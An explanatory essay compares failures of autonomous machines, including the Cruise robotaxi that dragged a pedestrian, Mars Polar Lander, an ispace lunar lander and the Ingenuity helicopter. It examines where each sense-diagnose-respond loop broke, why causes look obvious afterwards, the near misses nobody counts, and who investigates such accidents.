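Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The taxi could not have predicted the first collision, Carrier Management (2024) reports. It slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her, then lost track of her. She had fallen, and much of her body, except her legs, was outside its laser scanner's view. The left wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped.

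The taxi then had to either stay where it was or pull over. In a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi's estimate of its position was also wrong. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little reason to move even if the impact had been from the side.

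Both the diagnosis and the response failed. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of it and lost track of her at the moment of impact. Her sudden absence was evidence that she might be under the car, much as the missing stock checks pointed to the faulty service in the online shop.

Under the expected-loss rule, pulling over was the wrong response even if a side collision seemed more likely. Suppose staying still in traffic has a loss of 1, while pulling over has a loss of 0 if no one is under the car and 1,000 if someone is. The taxi should then stay still whenever the chance that someone is under it exceeds 0.1%.

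Cruise recalled its software on 7 November 2023. The company said the same problem could occur after other collisions in which a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

### Where the loop broke

| | Mars Polar Lander (probable) | ispace lander | Ingenuity, Flight 72 | Cruise taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sensed | A brief signal from a leg sensor | A sudden rise in altitude | Too few features on the ground | An impact, then no pedestrian |
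| What it concluded | It had landed | The sensor had failed | No reliable estimate of sideways speed | Another vehicle or object had hit its side |
| What was true | The legs had unfolded | The ground had dropped by about 3 km | It was moving sideways too fast | The pedestrian was under the car |
| What it did | Shut off its engines at 40 m | Ignored the sensor | Landed hard | Pulled over |
| Step that failed | Detect | Diagnose | Respond | Diagnose and respond |

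None of these accidents seems to have begun with a broken part. The leg sensors gave a false signal that was normal for their type, the rangefinder measured correctly, and the helicopter's camera was photographing smooth sand. A diagnostic program that considered only broken parts could not have found the cause. The assumptions that failed were about how a sensor behaves when a leg unfolds, the shape of the ground, and where a pedestrian can be after a collision.

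Features meant to keep the machines safe also contributed to the accidents. Mars Polar Lander shut off its engines quickly to avoid tipping over, ispace added its filter to protect the lander from a bad sensor, and the taxi pulled over to get out of traffic. Engineers therefore need to test a safeguard in situations where it should do nothing, as well as in those it was built for. A brief false touchdown or a real cliff would have tested the landers' software in ways that a simulated sensor failure did not.

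The machines had very different amounts of time to correct a mistake. After Mars Polar Lander shut off its engines, it would have hit the ground in a little over two seconds. ispace's lander continued its descent long enough to collect more evidence. The taxi had already stopped. Moving again was irreversible, but staying there would have left it free to pull over later, once it or a remote operator had established where the pedestrian was.

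### Why a cause looks obvious afterwards

Gomez and colleagues use Mars Polar Lander to argue for model-based diagnosis, saying that such a program could detect the conflict between a touchdown signal and an altimeter reading high above the ground. But the JPL board reports that the software began to use the touchdown sensors as soon as the radar was switched off, so a diagnostic program would have had to infer from the last radar reading that a lander 40 metres up could not reach the ground in a hundredth of a second. That rule is easy to put in a model, but only if an engineer thinks of it, and that engineer could also have added the missing line of code.

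After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL specialists looked for ways the coming landing could fail. Their list included this failure, an early signal from a touchdown sensor. They had no concerns about it after the contractor described the software and its tests, and they issued their final report two days before the lander arrived. The problem was hard to pick out because it was one of many on the list and seemed to be resolved.

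Early accounts of Ingenuity's Flight 71 show the same effect. Digital Trends reported that the flight had lasted 35 seconds instead of 125 and that the helicopter had apparently landed safely. The landing looks like a clear warning now that the helicopter's sideways speed has been estimated.

### Successes and near misses that nobody counts

Cruise stated in its recall document that its cars pulled over after many collisions, but it didn't say how many of those decisions were right. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the rule for pulling over was usually sound or had worked by luck.

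An error that never causes an accident may stay hidden. Mars Polar Lander had a backup radio receiver, and its software was supposed to switch to it after a long period without commands. After landing, however, the timer for that period would not start until a command arrived, so it would never have started if the main receiver had failed during the descent. In some cases, a separate script would have switched receivers a few days later. The JPL board didn't think this error had caused the loss. Testing had missed it because every test included commands after the simulated landing. Engineers found it only when they searched for possible causes of the lander's silence, and they might not have found it if the landing had succeeded.

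Published reports of near misses can fill part of this gap. IEEE Spectrum reports that on an earlier Ingenuity flight, the loss of a single camera image made the helicopter fly erratically, but it still landed within five metres of its target. JPL traced the cause from the flight's data, and the helicopter remained able to fly.

### Who investigates

The organisation that operated the machine also ran or paid for each of these investigations. JPL's board included outside members from industry and universities, but a JPL engineer led it. ispace analysed its own flight data.

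The Cruise case shows how much outsiders may depend on the operator to learn what happened. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise at first told some regulators only that the taxi had stopped after hitting the pedestrian, and left out the dragging. Cruise acknowledges that this was part of the reason California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The company then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

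The technical findings are also hard to check independently. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis of the accident mostly on the law firm's report and Exponent's, and the public version of Exponent's report is redacted.
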